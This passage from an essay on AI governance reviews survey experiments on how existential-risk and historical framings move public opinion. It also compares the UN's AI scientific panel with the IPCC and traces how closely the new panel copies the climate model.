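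Reading items about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk expected present harms to matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which is some support for the critics. But this drop did not appear in the third experiment, which was larger. People thought present harms were more likely than extinction, whatever they had read.

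These results weaken the complaint as it applies to ordinary readers. They are weaker evidence about legislators, who can care about two problems but have time to hold a hearing on only one. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions in the same survey that showed people the headlines, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

Campaigners, by contrast, worry that talk of extinction does not move people enough. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has not produced lasting public pressure, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. They find that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. This is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry most about present harms. The Institute for Law & AI's review of metaphors cites a similar argument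 about weapons campaigns, that vivid accounts of injuries helped the campaigns to ban landmines and blinding lasers but worked less well against "killer robots", which had few victims.

A comparison with the fight against Hitler might make the danger from AI easier to imagine, since most people already have a picture of that war, but none of these experiments tested whether it does. Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of harm that people read about, and Blair and colleagues used Munich to justify defending Taiwan. Neither study shows whether reading about Churchill and Stalin makes people more willing to support a treaty with China, or whether reading about the Manhattan Project makes them less willing.

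Such a test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give everyone the same facts about AI and the same draft treaty. One group would also read a comparison with the wartime alliance, another a comparison with the race for the bomb, and a third an argument of equal length without any history. If baseline support for the treaty were about 50 per cent, each group would need roughly 800 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 7 percentage points between two groups. A fourth group that read both comparisons would be closer to real life.

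### Who wants international rules

How opinion is already divided matters too, because an effect of a few points can decide a close question but not a lopsided one. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, which varied at random in whether they prioritized safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

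The clearest preference was for safety. People chose a proposal that put safety first about 12 points more often than one that put innovation first. They preferred international to national rules by only about 3 points, though the preference was stronger for AI in warfare. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain favoured international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. A treaty would most need to bind China and the United States, where the public was least keen on international rules.

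Americans and Chinese people might still accept a treaty. Respondents rated even the less popular kinds of regulation above the midpoint of the scale, and none of the proposals covered superintelligence or a halt. American opinion in particular looks evenly balanced enough that a good argument could matter, whether or not it draws on history.

### Do leaders choose the comparison or the policy first?

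Unlike survey respondents, leaders have advisers, secret information and a strong interest in defending their past decisions. Khong's study of the private Vietnam papers remains the best case that analogies shape their choices. He tried to explain why Johnson raised the pressure on North Vietnam gradually and kept ground troops out of it. If Johnson had only wanted to avoid another Munich, he could have bombed the North much harder or invaded it. Khong argues that the Korean War made Johnson cautious, because China had entered that war in 1950 as American troops approached the Chinese border.

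Sceptics can reply that nobody needed an analogy to fear a war with China. They can also point out that officials choose arguments to persuade in private meetings as well as in public, particularly when the president is in the room.

*Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process* (Taylor and Rourke, 1995) examined members of Congress during the Gulf crisis, which was being compared to both Munich and Vietnam. Its result went against most earlier work, which had treated such comparisons as a cause of policy. This may be because party alone predicts most of the House votes on authorising force, leaving little for the comparisons to explain. In the January 1991 vote, all but three Republicans voted in favour and about two-thirds of Democrats voted against.

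The two views lead to different expectations, which historians can check against the record:

| Evidence | If the comparison shaped the decision | If it only justified the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Private papers | It appears before the leader settles on a policy | It appears afterwards, or only in speeches |
| Details of the policy | They follow from the comparison | The comparison would suit several policies equally well |
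| Somebody points out a flaw | The leader reconsiders the policy | The leader keeps the policy and may change the comparison |
| Party and interests | Allies who remember different events disagree | Allies agree, whatever they remember |

The Vietnam record is mixed by these standards. In support of Khong, officials discussed Korea and Munich in private while the decision was still open. But Johnson publicly acknowledged that Vietnam was a different kind of war and kept his policy anyway, which supports the sceptics.

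Some recent historical comparisons for AI seem to justify decisions more than shape them. American officials have likened the Genesis Mission to both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. A secret weapons project and a public flight to the Moon would suggest quite different plans, so neither comparison can have determined much of the plan for the Genesis Mission. Hendrycks used nuclear history to argue for global cooperation in 2023 and for deterrence by sabotage in 2025. The two ideas are compatible, but the history did not determine which he recommended. When Amodei came to support slowing down in 2026, he gave the pace of AI progress and the attack on Hugging Face as his reasons. Private records might change this conclusion, but companies and governments have not released them.

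Blair and colleagues raise a puzzle for the view that leaders use historical analogies only to persuade the public. If citing experts persuades people just as well, why use history? History may help leaders think, as Khong believed, or leaders may overestimate its appeal to voters. Blair and colleagues suggest repeating their experiments on officials and expect similar results, because earlier work found that effects on the public usually appear among elites too.

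A comparison that a leader first uses only to justify a decision can also constrain later ones. A president who has told voters that a retreat would be another Munich will find it harder to retreat later, even if he never believed the comparison. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right about the same leader at different times.

### The climate panel as a template

The influence of a comparison is easier to trace in an institution, because institutions have written rules. In December 2018 France and Canada announced plans for an international panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The first Trump administration resisted the idea, and in 2020 the planned panel became a looser partnership of governments and experts. The United Nations then took up the idea, and in August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific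 Panel on AI.

The drafters copied the AI panel's basic task from the climate panel, the IPCC, which assesses existing research without doing its own. The resolution also repeats, almost word for word, the IPCC's best-known restriction, that its reports are relevant to policy but not prescriptive. The AI panel's findings go to a new annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, much as the IPCC's findings feed into the UN climate talks.

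They changed almost everything about who is in charge and how quickly the work gets done:

| | Climate panel | AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 195 governments, which choose scientists to lead the work | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity for three years |
| Main reports | Every five to eight years | Every year |
| Who approves the summary | Governments, line by line | The experts |
| Subject | Climate change, its effects and possible responses | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI, excluding military uses |

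The faster timetable makes sense because a report on the climate panel's schedule would be out of date long before it appeared. At the rate METR measured in November 2026, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about tenfold in a year. Excluding military uses probably made the AI panel easier for governments to accept, but it also leaves out the field in which Lundgren and Tallberg found the strongest public support for international rules.

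Dropping line-by-line approval was a bigger risk. The procedure is slow and lets governments soften the wording, but it also makes it harder for them to disown the summary later. The United States wanted governments to have this role when the IPCC began in 1988, partly because the Reagan administration did not want independent scientists setting the agenda. The AI panel gives that role to independent experts, and the American government has objected to it. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

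The comparison clearly influenced the panel's design, since the borrowed wording is hard to explain otherwise. It is less clear that the comparison persuaded governments to have a panel at all. The UN often sets up scientific bodies, and many countries without large AI companies had their own reasons for wanting a say in AI. The climate precedent is also modest. Governments signed a convention on climate change two years after the IPCC's first report in 1990, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60 per cent.
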